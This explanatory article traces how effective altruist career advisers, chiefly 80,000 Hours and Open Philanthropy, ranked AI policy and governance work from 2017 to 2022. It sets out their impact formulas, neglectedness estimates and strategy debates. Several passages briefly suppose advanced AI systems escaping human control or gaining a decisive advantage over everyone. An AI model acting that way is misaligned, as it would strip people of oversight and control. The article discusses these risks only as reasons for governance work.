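# AI policy and governance as an effective altruist career path, 2017–2022

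## What is effective altruist career advice, and what does it mean by AI governance?

Between 2017 and 2022, career advisers in the effective altruism movement ranked work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy among the most valuable careers. The best known of these advisers, the non-profit 80,000 Hours, urged people in the United States and Britain to take jobs in government, think tanks, research institutes and AI companies because it expected decisions made there to matter a great deal one day. Few governments were thinking about advanced AI at the time. The recommendation was based on a general method for comparing careers, which applies equally to work on malaria or factory farming, and on a view about how much the distant future matters.

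### Effective altruism and longtermism

Effective altruism is a research field and a social movement. Its adherents look for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and try to act on what they find. Scholars at Oxford University first formalized the idea, and according to *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply it. The standard example comes from global health. Governments of rich countries typically spend over $1 million to save a life, while insecticide-treated bednets in the poorest countries save a child's life for about $5,500 on average. Anyone who gives the two lives equal weight, as effective altruists try to do, has a strong reason to send the money abroad.

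Many in the movement extend the same impartiality to people who do not exist yet. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists argue that future lives matter as much as present ones, that most people who will ever live are still to come unless some catastrophe intervenes, and that what people do now may predictably change how those lives go. The last premise is the easiest to doubt, since the effects of most actions become impossible to trace within a few decades. Longtermists tend to reply that some catastrophes, above all human extinction, would be permanent, so lowering the odds of one affects the whole future after it.

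Effective altruists worry about advanced AI because people might lose control of systems far more capable than themselves, or a small elite might use such systems to seize lasting power. Neither fear requires longtermism, because both outcomes would be terrible for people alive today. But longtermism raises the stakes, and so moves AI higher in a ranking of problems.

### 80,000 Hours and its main funder

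Ben Todd and William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in 2011, when they were about to graduate from Oxford and could find no career advice that compared jobs by how much good they did. The name is roughly the number of hours in a career, based on 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. 80,000 Hours publishes guides, runs a podcast and a job board, and advises people one to one, all for free. It writes mainly for people aged 18 to 45 in English-speaking countries who have real choices about their work, and it aims some of its services at unusually ambitious people. By early 2026, it had advised more than 7,500 people individually, and more than 3,000 people had reported significantly changing their career plans because of it. The second figure is self-reported and covers every problem area.

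In its first years the organisation strongly emphasised "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. According to an account on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, the organisation shifted towards direct work from around 2015, especially research, advocacy and policy. Advising people on direct work requires far more knowledge of particular institutions than advising donors, who can rely on charities to have that knowledge.

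The main funder of 80,000 Hours is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). When it changed its name, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had given over $4 billion with Tuna and Moskovitz and had first worked on AI safety in 2015. Its grants also supported several of the institutes where AI policy careers began. Open Philanthropy devised the scheme for ranking problems that 80,000 Hours later developed, so the adviser and its funder used similar criteria.

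### How the method compares careers

The scheme starts with the problem a job addresses. Its popular version asks whether the problem is large, neglected and possible to make progress on. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the three factors exact meanings:

- **Scale** is how much better the world would be if people solved the problem.
- **Tractability**, which 80,000 Hours usually calls solvability, is the fraction of the remaining problem that people would solve by doubling the effort on it.
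- **Neglectedness** is how few people and resources the problem receives already.

With these definitions the factors multiply. For a problem that already has a fair number of workers, the good that one more of them does is roughly

value of solving the whole problem × share solved by doubling the effort ÷ number of people already working on it.

The division at the end reflects diminishing returns. The first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities, leaving less valuable ones for those who come later. As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* suggests that if one of two equally large problems receives ten times the resources, progress on it will be about ten times harder. The rule may fail for very small fields. While fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, each newcomer can make the others more productive, so returns may rise.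 Policy for advanced AI may well have been in that position in 2017.

An example with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. Suppose solving either problem A or problem B would do a million units of good. Ten thousand people work on A, and doubling their number would solve 10% of it. Only 100 people work on B, and doubling their number would solve 1% of it. One more person on A then contributes 1,000,000 × 0.10 ÷ 10,000, or 10 units, while one more on B contributes 1,000,000 × 0.01 ÷ 100, or 100 units. Working on B is therefore ten times better, even though B is ten times harder to make progress on. But someone who would be only a twentieth as good at the work on B as at the work on A would contribute 5 units on B, so A is the better choice for them.

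The 1% in this example could mean that doubling the effort would reliably solve a hundredth of the problem, or that it would have a one in a hundred chance of solving all of it and otherwise achieve nothing. The framework scores the two the same because it uses expected value, which is the sum of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *Expected value*, a rescue effort with a 10% chance of saving 100 people is worth 10 lives, the same as one with a 20% chance of saving 50. AI policy looks much more like the second case, the gamble. Most people who enter the field will never take part in a historic decision, and the case for entering it depends on the few who do.

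80,000 Hours rarely makes explicit estimates of what a career will achieve, preferring proxies such as the three factors above. It also advises against harmful jobs even when the expected benefits seem to outweigh the harm, and it would refuse a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world's future and a 49% chance of ending the world, although such a bet arguably has positive expected value.

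When 80,000 Hours publishes scores for problems, it uses a logarithmic scale on which two points stand for a factor of ten, so problems A and B would differ by two points. It regards a gap of four points or more as grounds for reasonable confidence and a gap of three or less as a close call, so the comparison between A and B would be a close call. The actual scores from 2016 were further apart. *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that risks from AI ranked first of ten areas and were scored as over a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries, which ranked last.

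80,000 Hours does not believe that the true differences between problems are as large as the factor of a thousand its scores imply, since each input is a rough judgement and adding them up compounds the error. The scores also depend heavily on the value placed on future people. In the table for scoring scale, a 1% reduction in the risk of extinction earns 14 points, the same as ending extreme poverty and two more than curing cancer. 80,000 Hours says that it took a longtermist view here, and it invites readers with other values to substitute their own. AI's lead would probably shrink, perhaps by a lot, for a reader who cared less about distant generations.

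A pressing problem does not by itself make a good job. In 80,000 Hours' *What does a fulfilling, high-impact career look like for you?* the formula for a whole career is

expected impact = pressingness of the problem × effectiveness of the opportunity × personal fit.

The middle term includes what 80,000 Hours calls leverage, meaning the resources a job lets someone direct, including their own labour. Government work offers a lot of leverage because a junior official may influence a budget many times larger than anything they could ever donate. Personal fit is the person's chance of excelling in the job. Because it multiplies the other terms, a job with very poor fit will usually achieve little, however important the problem is.

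The idea of career capital also did much to shape the advice on AI. Career capital is the stock of skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that raises a person's later impact. 80,000 Hours' *What should you look for in a job?* adds savings to the list and recommends enough to live on for at least six months. It advises that people early in their careers should generally put career capital ahead of immediate impact, and that the less certain they are about the long run, the more they should favour kinds that are useful in many roles. On this reasoning, a graduate who hopes to work on AI policy one day may do well to spend several years in a legislator's office working on unrelated issues. This is sensible enough over a 40-year career, but it makes the advice hard to check, because a decade without visible results can still count as preparation.

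### Strategy, policy and governance

Writers on AI in this period used "strategy", "policy" and "governance" loosely, with overlapping meanings. Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described AI policy as "the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI" in *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which 80,000 Hours published in 2017. He chose "societal" because companies and other bodies make such decisions as well as governments.

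AI governance means the norms, laws, policies and institutions, public and private, that shape how people develop and use AI. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Luke Muehlhauser set out Open Philanthropy's priorities and divided the work into research, which aims to find out what good governance would be, and practice, which aims to get governments, companies and others to adopt it. AI strategy is the part of the research that deals with the largest questions, such as whether few or many people should control powerful AI, whether rival states can avoid racing each other to build it, and which problems researchers should take up first. The practical side, also called AI policy implementation, includes work such as drafting a rule on the export of computer chips and persuading a ministry to enforce it.

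Another distinction is between policy for the AI of the day and policy for far more capable systems. Brundage called the first short-term and listed liability for driverless cars, algorithmic bias, small-scale job losses and automated surveillance as examples. Long-term policy dealt with issues that arise only with much more advanced AI, or become much more serious with it, such as systems that escape human control and instability between states over human-level or superintelligent machines. The labels are a little misleading because the distinction depends on how capable the AI is, and only indirectly on date. Brundage granted that the distinction was not very solid and that the "long-term" issues might arise sooner than many expected. Brundage estimated, without giving a count, that less than 10% of all AI policy work was specifically about highly capable future systems.

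Open Philanthropy called its concern "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition covers only the software's effects, not its abilities or how it works, so software could qualify without being generally intelligent. For example, Muehlhauser describes an unlikely scenario in which narrow systems automate parts of American and Russian nuclear command and so become the main cause of an unintended large-scale war.

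Muehlhauser thought that relatively few people in AI governance shared this focus, and that the others had understandable reasons. The issues were speculative, lay beyond the planning horizon of most organisations, and might prove intractable until later. This matters for ranking problems because 80,000 Hours itself counts neglect in a problem's favour only if others are overlooking it for bad reasons, and being unable to do anything useful yet would be quite a good reason.

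### The field from 2014 to 2017

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, became a *New York Times* best-seller and did much to raise public interest in the dangers of advanced AI. Bostrom argued that machines much more intelligent than people could be very hard to control, and that the problem of making them act on human values, now known as the alignment problem, needed work well in advance. Technical research picked up over the next few years. Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, and others founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and OpenAI opened in 2015 with over $1 billion in funding commitments and safety among its stated aims. In 2017 Brundage wrote that the number of people doing technical safety research had grown dramatically.

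Governments had started to pay attention to AI, though mostly to existing systems. In 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which drew on four workshops around the United States. Brundage thought it was arguably the best written of the government reports then available, and a good summary of current thinking on short-term policy. But Brundage wanted readers to examine critically its claim that the right policy for the present was the same whether one cared about near or distant issues. If that were true, a specialist in far more capable AI would have had little to do in government, at least for the time being.

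Hardly anyone held such a post. Brundage was unsure where in government long-term policy research would best fit, but tentatively suggested the defence and intelligence agencies and the White House science office. The guide's "nearly comprehensive" list of places outside government doing serious long-term work, or likely to do so soon, has only eight entries, even after later updates. Three of them, DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI, were building AI.

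## How did AI policy rise in the career rankings between 2017 and 2022?

80,000 Hours ranked AI highly as a problem before it ranked AI policy highly as a career. Risks from AI came first in its scores for 2016, but until some time in 2017 its careers ranking page put consulting and technology entrepreneurship at the top, according to 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017). The change began with Brundage's guide, which was online by early June 2017. By August 2018, 80,000 Hours had put "AI policy and strategy" first in a numbered list of ten recommended paths.

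80,000 Hours kept revising the guide afterwards. The text now online links to a forum post from 2022, so some of its wording is later than 2017. Other passages, such as a remark that OpenAI had not existed two years before, clearly date from the first version.

### What the guide recommended

Brundage gave three reasons for working on the policy questions straight away. Solutions could take a long time to implement. Some questions would be easier to settle while AI was less advanced, because fewer people would have fixed views or interests to defend. And nobody knew when particular capabilities would arrive, so a sudden advance was possible. The first and third reasons reinforce each other. If a treaty takes ten years to negotiate and the systems it should govern might exist in five, it makes sense to start now, even if the most likely date is thirty years away.

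Part of the argument was that policy work on highly capable future systems was neglected. He estimated that it made up less than 10% of AI policy work. Work on nearer-term issues, such as rules for driverless cars and drones, was larger and growing faster.

Brundage sorted the jobs into four roles: direct research, work inside governments and companies, advocacy, and recruitment, which meant persuading suitable people that the subject mattered and helping them find employers. He wrote at length only about the first two and referred readers to 80,000 Hours' profile on promoting effective altruism for the others.

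In his account, practitioners gather views from interested parties, negotiate with colleagues over what is feasible, and carry out the result. They need stronger social skills than researchers do. He advised them to seek increasingly senior posts in government or major AI companies, which would give them a better chance of deciding policy as AI matured. Because he thought no one could yet tell which office would matter most, he wanted them to stay flexible and be ready to enter or leave government when power changed hands.

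Brundage listed eight options for long-term research outside government. Five were academic centres or think tanks: the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), two Cambridge University centres listed as one entry, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Center for a New American Security in Washington, and Harvard's Belfer Center. The other three were AI developers, and at two of them, DeepMind and OpenAI, the guide confidently recommends only jobs in areas such as safety, policy and security. Employers were much easier to find for short-term policy work, and ranged from the Brookings Institution and RAND to McKinsey and the Federal Aviation Administration. Brundage thought these jobs were less likely to have a large impact, but were a necessary or useful step towards long-term work for many people. He took a similar view of state and local government, except in prominent places such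 as California, whose rules other governments might copy.

He wanted entrants to be familiar with many disciplines and expert in at least one. Political science covers well-studied parallels such as nuclear arms races, law covers the tools a government has for influencing a technology, and economics covers the game theory of coordination. He thought specialists in security and intelligence were underrepresented in the field. He also thought everyone needed to know some AI. His rule of thumb was to read about three AI papers a week until one could pass for a researcher in casual conversation at a conference, even without being able to write such a paper. An undergraduate might combine computer science with political science, public policy or economics.

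Reading could teach people only part of what they needed to know, because officials seldom write down how to get things done, who the key people are and which subjects are closed to discussion. Brundage recommended internships in the White House, Congress, a federal agency or a company's policy division. For people with a recent doctorate, he suggested the policy fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and in Britain, jobs in Parliament and the civil service. He was particularly enthusiastic about AI researchers moving into policy, because so few people there had a strong technical background. In some cases, he argued, these researchers would influence AI more by changing what an organisation or a country did than by working on separate technical projects.

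### Why research came before advocacy

Brundage put research ahead of advocacy because advocates had few good proposals to promote. Robert Wiblin (2017) drew out this reasoning in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, an interview that 80,000 Hours published on 6 June as the first episode of its podcast. Carrick Flynn, another Oxford researcher, made a related argument in a 2017 post.

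Brundage compared the state of AI policy with that of technical safety a few years earlier. After *Superintelligence* appeared, safety researchers could describe their problem and what a solution would look like, but they had no concrete research agenda. Several agendas followed, and then some technical progress. Brundage thought policy had reached only the first of these stages. Researchers knew they wanted to avoid an arms race, and they had agreed on broad principles at a conference at Asilomar in California that year, but he said "we don't yet have anything super actionable".

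Brundage gave Wiblin one example of the kind of proposal he wanted. A developer that fears losing its lead has a reason to skimp on safety, and *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues at Oxford, had modelled a contest in which competitors do just that. Simply asking developers to hold back would mean asking them to act against their interests. But they might agree among themselves that anyone who wanted the latest breakthroughs or computing power had to accept safety monitoring and follow certain practices. A company that wanted to stay at the frontier would then have a selfish reason to take part. Brundage stressed that he had not worked the idea out fully. It left open, for instance, who would do the monitoring and why the leading company would share anything.

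Advocates could also do harm. Telling governments that machine intelligence would give them an advantage over their rivals, while saying too little about cooperation, could make an arms race more likely. Sensational claims or poor analysis could discredit the whole field. Brundage did recommend that governments immediately employ some people who understood AI. But he told Wiblin that he was wary of rushing to put governments in charge of the longer-term issues, because he feared it would only intensify the competition.

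He expected it to be years before long-term policy practice, as opposed to research, became especially critical. By then people would know more about which organisations mattered, so readers without clear credentials could reasonably spend the next few years gaining knowledge and experience.

This ordering is slightly at odds with his second reason for urgency. If views and interests harden over time, a proposal that takes researchers eight years to perfect will meet more resistance than a rougher one would have at the start. But a bad policy adopted early can also become hard to remove. Which risk is worse probably depends on how much researchers can learn before powerful systems exist, and in 2017 nobody had much evidence about that.

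### Beckstead's appendix

The guide's first appendix gives advice from Nick Beckstead, who researched and funded AI work at Open Philanthropy. Asked which questions he most wanted answered, Beckstead began with how to safely deploy AI systems of very broad scope, including how rival developers might agree on what counts as a risky deployment. He also wanted someone to describe the most plausible ways transformative AI might come about, and how companies, governments and researchers could usefully respond to each. Last, he asked which milestones would best track progress towards transformative AI, and how likely each was to be reached within 5, 10 and 15 years.

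Beckstead thought that a smart and very self-directed person could make progress on such questions alone because the field was so undeveloped. He considered 50 to 500 hours, or roughly one week to three months of full-time work, a reasonable amount of time to spend finding out whether they could. The result might be a paper that gave a helpful overview of one question or explained a small part of it particularly well. When asked in Brundage's guide for advice that others would not give, he again suggested trying a question independently for a few months, with a grant if necessary, while talking to as many serious thinkers on the subject as possible.

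Beckstead's other answers show how undeveloped the field was. He did not know many people who could supervise a doctorate in AI policy, and named only Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Oxford, as the best bet. Asked for the biggest breakthrough in AI policy so far, he offered two general reasons to worry about AI rather than policy proposals. One was that very rapid progress might give some person, group or AI system a decisive advantage over everyone else. The other was that the alignment problem might be hard and needed solving before anyone had a superintelligent system. He also thought skill at office politics was very important for practitioners but less essential for researchers.

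### From the first list to first place, 2017–2019

In 2017, 80,000 Hours drew up its first explicit list of "priority paths", the careers it ranks among the most valuable for people who suit them. It started from a survey of leaders in the effective altruism community, then added its own analysis of what was holding back work on its top problems and its judgement about where it could most easily help people enter. The list featured several roles that it had focused on less before, including AI safety policy, AI safety strategy, China expertise and work on biological risks.

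Technical research was still ahead of AI policy in 2017. 80,000 Hours called technical research its largest focus area of the year and the most urgent place to contribute. It had influenced more than 15 people who were in graduate school and aimed to do technical safety research. It gave five examples of people in AI policy and strategy. Two already worked in government and planned to focus more on AI safety, and three were at top universities and had switched to the subject.

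In the same review, 80,000 Hours corrected its earlier advice on career capital. It had promoted the idea so successfully that some readers were going into consulting or software to gain flexible skills. It now said that most people focused on its top problems should enter a priority path directly, or perhaps go to graduate school, because skills and contacts specific to a problem were usually worth more. The difference between preparing and entering was less clear for AI policy than for most careers, since a junior government post counts as both.

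80,000 Hours also hired Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, to work full-time on AI policy. His job was to find the field's most pressing shortages of people and help fill them. General advisers knew too little about the area to help experienced applicants easily, and a specialist might do better. The organization also saw a risk that its online material might draw unqualified people into AI policy, where they could make coordination harder and start harmful projects.

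80,000 Hours published its main public write-up of the priority paths on 12 August 2018, in *The highest impact career paths our research has identified so far* (2018). It announced the write-up on the EA Forum on 30 September, in *These are the world’s highest impact career paths according to our research* (2018). AI policy and strategy was now number one on the list and technical AI safety research number two. The other eight were grantmaking, jobs in effective altruist organisations, operations management, global priorities research, biological risks, China expertise, earning to give in quantitative trading, and the psychology of decision-making. The Forum summary describes all ten as extremely competitive. It does not explain the order, so being number one may not mean that 80,000 Hours thought policy better than technical research.

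80,000 Hours' review of 2018, published in May 2019, offers similar but inconclusive evidence. 80,000 Hours again named AI policy first among its examples of priority paths. In the notes, it reported that it had raised its bar for recommending technical research, and that fewer people had moved into it as a result. It considered the article with the list probably its most important publication of 2018, because its views on the best paths had not been clear before.

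The notes also contain Bowerman's first results, from a survey of 134 people in the community about what kept them from entering AI policy. The most common obstacle was a lack of information about concrete options, followed by a lack of credentials and funding. By the end of the year 80,000 Hours had advised 46 people on this path. It scored each career change it had helped bring about at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, according to how much good it expected its own contribution to do. Specialist advice on AI policy had produced 0.3 points an hour, the same as general advice given in 2018. With weights that the organisation thought more accurate, the figures were 0.7 for specialist advice and 0.4 for general advice. The samples were tiny, and the most valuable changes took more than a year on average to show up, so the comparison is weak evidence that specialist advice worked better.

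The survey result helps explain why 80,000 Hours published Bowerman's article on US AI policy careers in January 2019, since people who lack information about their options can use a detailed guide. The article included a numerical case for working in government. 80,000 Hours last updated it in July 2023, according to its topic archive.

### The position in 2021 and 2022

The next full statement was a career review from October 2021, which Todd (2021) reposted on the EA Forum on 9 November as *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*. The surviving copy mentions a vacancy "as of December 2021", so someone edited it later. 80,000 Hours marked the path as recommended and said it might be the best way for people well suited to it to have a social impact. It considered research and implementation in AI policy as important as technical safety work, and more neglected.

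The entry requirements were high. Researchers would typically need to be able to get into a top-ten graduate school in a relevant subject. People aiming for government would ideally be US citizens, be patient with bureaucracy, and have nothing in their past that might cause trouble in a politically sensitive job. The preferred graduate study was machine learning at a top-ten computer science school, with law at Yale or Harvard among the alternatives. Todd still advised spending the first few years on learning, meeting people and research "rather than pushing for a specific proposal".

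Advice on choosing between research and practice changed considerably after 2017. Brundage had steered people with research experience towards research and thought practice could wait. According to the 2021 review, research positions were scarce and very competitive, though slowly opening up, while policy positions "could absorb hundreds of people". Anyone who could not get a research job could keep building expertise or focus on policy positions. For most readers, the realistic path had therefore become government and the institutions around it, even though there were still few proposals to implement there.

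80,000 Hours had not yet replaced its 2021 review at the end of 2022, so AI policy's rank at that point has to be inferred. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a problem profile that 80,000 Hours published in August 2022, gives the problem the highest priority and lists strategy and policy research next to technical research as promising options. According to the profile, people will also have to put policies in place if worthwhile ones are developed. AI policy was therefore still among the top recommendations as 2023 began, although it is unclear whether 80,000 Hours put it above technical research. In a new review in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT had made AI regulation a popular subject, 80,000 Hours divided the field into six kinds of work, adding auditing and international coordination to the older roles. It still found few concrete public proposals ready for adoption.

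### How many people were already doing this work?

The claim that policy was more neglected than technical safety depends on very rough headcounts. In 2017 Brundage described dramatic growth in technical research and called policy relatively more neglected, but gave no number for either. In the 2021 review, Todd put the technical community at perhaps 20 to 50 full-time researchers, compared with "only a handful" working on strategy or policy with a long-term perspective.

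80,000 Hours' formula divides the value of extra work by the number of people already doing it. By this measure, if "a handful" means five, one more person in policy would do 4 to 10 times as much good as one more in technical safety, provided the two fields were otherwise equal.

But this figure fits badly with another in the same review. Todd also wrote that until recently it had been very hard to enter the path as a researcher without quickly becoming one of the top 30 or so people in the field, which implies that the field had at least 30 people. Dividing by 30 instead of 5 makes an extra person in policy between 0.7 and 1.7 times as valuable as one in technical safety, which is no clear advantage. Perhaps the 30 included part-timers or people who worked mostly on nearer-term issues, or the two estimates came from different years.

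The handful of people counted as working on long-term AI policy excludes everyone working on existing AI systems, who did more than 90% of AI policy work by Brundage's estimate. He thought some of the same policy frameworks and tools might apply to more powerful systems. If so, long-term policy was less neglected than that count suggests, though it is unclear by how much.

Both groups were also small enough to make the formula doubtful. 80,000 Hours itself says that returns may rise with each newcomer while a field has fewer than about 100 people, in which case having fewer colleagues is no advantage. In the 2021 review, Todd said that the field was hard to break into because it lacked mentors and positions, and that researchers had yet to formalise its key questions. The most able people could do a lot of good by founding the field, but others might have contributed more in technical safety,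 which had supervisors and established problems.

*Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* estimated in 2022 that about 300 people worldwide were working directly on the problem, in technical and policy work combined. That is roughly 5 to 12 times the total implied by the 2021 review, which was less than a year old. Growth can hardly explain the whole difference. More likely, the 2021 figures were already out of date, or they counted only full-time researchers while the 2022 estimate included many others.

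## What policies were people supposed to promote?

In 2017 Brundage thought that advocates of AI policy had few good proposals to promote. That September Carrick Flynn suggested that this was because the field had to do its work in a certain order and was stuck at the first stage. Flynn, who ran for Congress in 2022, had been the main recruiter at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme. He wrote in a personal capacity, after Brundage, Muehlhauser and ten others had commented on his drafts.

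### Flynn's chain of bottlenecks

Flynn began with questions so broad and ill-defined that nobody yet knew how to study them. They included whether one actor or many would end up with powerful AI, how openly researchers should publish, and how rival states could avoid an arms race. The answers depend on one another and on how the technology develops. Flynn coined the term "disentanglement research" for breaking such questions into manageable parts.

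Ben Garfinkel, one of the commenters, gave the example of how AI might develop. It might improve gradually, as industrial machinery did, leap from roughly the systems of 2017 to ones that outdo people at almost everything, or follow a path unlike either. Without a good classification of these scenarios, researchers could not say even that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C.

Once someone had untangled a question, ordinary specialists could take over. Flynn wanted experts on China, international relations, forecasting, economics and law. Their findings would show which outcomes to aim for, other researchers would design policies to achieve them, and officials, lobbyists and company staff would get the policies adopted. Jade Leung, who also read the draft, noticed that Flynn had gone straight from strategy to implementation, without the design stage. Including it makes four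 stages, and the last three all depend on the first.

Recruiting more people would not fix this quickly. Flynn said he had tried disentanglement research and failed at it. He thought the ability was rare and not closely related to other talents, and he knew no way to find people who had it except to look for those who had already done such work well. Institutions were also short of capacity. The Future of Humanity Institute alone had four operations jobs to fill within a few months. One reviewer pointed out a circular problem: the field desperately needed new institutions, but people in it could not know which ones to build until they had answered more of the basic questions.

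Flynn advised people in government against promoting their best guesses in the meantime, because mistakes would be hard to undo. A legislature that has just passed a law after heavy lobbying is unlikely to pass its opposite, and starting an arms race is much easier than stopping one. He did not know whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether a national AI laboratory was desirable, or whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents. He also did not trust ordinary political instincts on these questions. He had heard thoughtful people give at least minimally plausible arguments that openness and competition law might be harmful, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cyber security might help, although none of them held these positions firmly.

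Flynn thought only three recommendations to governments were robust enough to make despite this uncertainty: fund safety research, commit to a principle that AI should serve the common good, and avoid arms races. Of these, an official could budget only for safety research. The common-good principle would require very few specific actions from a government, and avoiding arms races is a goal, with no method given for achieving it.

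Brundage tentatively added joint research projects between governments, sited in fairly neutral countries, with open membership and a strong commitment to the common good, but he doubted that this proposal was robust. He agreed that arms races were probably bad, but there were many ways to prevent or soften them and nobody knew which was best. A big new project might make leaks easier and politicise the subject too much. Governments could instead offer money and hardware to existing developers that opened themselves to inspection. Brundage saw drawbacks in that idea too and did not press it. He expected that any detailed proposal made so early would probably prove flawed.

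According to Flynn's endnotes, some reviewers accepted that disentanglement research existed but doubted that it was as central as he claimed. They disagreed with him about how many well-defined questions remained and how much answering them would advance the field. One did not think he had picked a good sample of the important questions, and another warned that his short list of robust recommendations might be controversial. If these reviewers were right, many more people could have been doing useful policy research in 2017 than Flynn supposed. Flynn expected most people who wanted to help, including very talented ones, to find it difficult to contribute directly in the near term, and he advised them to build skills and seek influential positions until the direction became clearer.

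### Goals that might do harm

Three years later Open Philanthropy was still short of goals to fund. In December 2020 Muehlhauser began his account of its AI governance grants with an example of the kind of success it hoped for. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ash Carter and other researchers wrote a report on the danger of losing control of Soviet nuclear weapons and presented it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter and the senators' aides then drafted a programme to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their arsenals, a goal that was good with little doubt. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

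Muehlhauser often could not tell whether reaching an intermediate goal for AI would do good or harm, a problem he called sign uncertainty. An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce AI risk" but broader than any single intervention. One of his two examples was tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might favour development in countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. The other was faster AI progress, which might bring economic growth that makes politics less zero-sum, or might leave too little time to develop and test safeguards.

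A chance of doing harm costs more than an ordinary chance of failure. In a footnote, Muehlhauser compared two imaginary grants of $1 million. One has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of achieving nothing, so its expected value is

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 units.

The other has the same chance of success, but it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm:

0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) = 20 units.

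Each unit of benefit now costs $50,000 instead of $25,000, although success is still twice as likely as harm. If the possible harm were 200 units, the grant would be worth nothing on average. Open Philanthropy tries to fund only work that meets a minimum expected benefit per dollar, and uncertainty about whether a goal would help or harm could push it below that minimum. Muehlhauser had encountered this uncertainty more often in AI governance than in technical alignment work.

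The same numbers show why a funder might pay for research first. Suppose a study could reveal whether the riskier grant would do harm. The funder could then decline the grant in those cases, which would bring the expected value back to 40 units. The study would therefore be worth up to 20 units, as much as the grant itself. Real studies rarely give such clear answers, but when a funder doesn't know whether a grant would help or harm, finding out which goals are good can easily be worth as much as pursuing one of them.

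Open Philanthropy directly supported a few goals, such as better methods for gaining high confidence in the safety of advanced AI systems. But Muehlhauser offered no concrete list of goals, explaining that expectations about how different ones would affect transformative AI were still changing greatly.

### Muehlhauser's three bottlenecks

Muehlhauser (2021), in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, went into more detail for readers already familiar with effective altruism. Since about 2015, Open Philanthropy had struggled to find enough good grants in AI governance to spend money as quickly as it wanted. He blamed three bottlenecks:

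- Very few people were sympathetic to longtermism, perhaps a few thousand worldwide, and even fewer had the interests, skills and experience to work on AI governance.
- The field lacked strategic clarity, meaning that it did not know well enough which intermediate goals were worth pursuing to act on them.
- It was hard to define research projects that would provide this clarity if the people doing them did not take a longtermist view themselves.

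These problems made each other worse. With clear goals, Open Philanthropy could have funded anyone who pursued them effectively, whatever their views on longtermism. But someone had to identify those goals first, few longtermists were available to do so, and other researchers tended to approach the questions differently. Most of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants had supported people who, as far as Muehlhauser knew, were not sympathetic to longtermism and might never have heard of it.

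Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field, and reported very little consensus on which would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely. He thought there might be less consensus than a few years earlier, perhaps simply because there were more veterans. Open Philanthropy did not need everyone to agree before it spent large sums on a goal, but he took the disagreement as a sign that the underlying questions were hard to resolve.

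This report, almost four years after Flynn's, was discouraging. Flynn had hoped that progress on the big questions would open up work for everybody else, and in the meantime 80,000 Hours had been steering people towards government. Muehlhauser and several others had tried to provide strategic clarity, but he was not sure the field had much more of it than before. He had learned most from forecasts of AI progress, studies of the computer chip supply chain, and a book by the economist Robin Hanson.

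He advised people to build credibility for "AI crunch time", his name for the years when the most consequential decisions would be made. He also recommended that most would-be strategists first work in a government or a leading AI company to learn what such organisations can and cannot do. This partly reverses Flynn's order, because if strategy depends on knowing how a ministry works, some people have to take government jobs before the strategy is worked out.

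### Hard, or merely neglected?

In a comment on *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* on 17 July 2021, a reader called weeatquince argued that almost nobody had seriously tried to identify intermediate goals, although the task was reasonably tractable. The commenter said that a serious attempt would have involved listing plausible goals, mapping out possible near-term futures and running tabletop exercises, and that the published research contained very little of this. While looking for gaps in that research, the commenter had repeatedly heard from people at GovAI and several similar organisations that policy research was not happening and that it was a task for some other organisation.

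The commenter, who had helped governments with long-term decisions, also proposed that the people with influence over AI should be well equipped to make good decisions when the critical time comes. This goal implies, for example, that armed forces that buy AI software should have clear lines of responsibility, and that if governments regulate AI, experts should lead the process and the rules should concern outcomes.

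In a reply two days later, Muehlhauser agreed that not much of this work was happening at any given time, but said that people had done a fair amount over the years without publishing it. It had usually failed to convince anyone not already sympathetic to its conclusions. There was no consensus even on the goal of making governments generally smarter about AI, although some of the objectors thought it unimportant rather than harmful.

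The two seem to have used different standards. weeatquince wanted goals sensible enough to start on, as a planner in forestry or risk management might. A grantmaker needs goals that beat other uses of the same money, and a safe but minor improvement can fail that test. The planner's standard is probably better for someone already working in a ministry, since officials have to write some rule for buying AI software whether or not it is the best use of their time. Muehlhauser's evidence also has an obvious weakness, because outsiders could not find the mistakes in unpublished work or build on it.

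### The survey of intermediate goals

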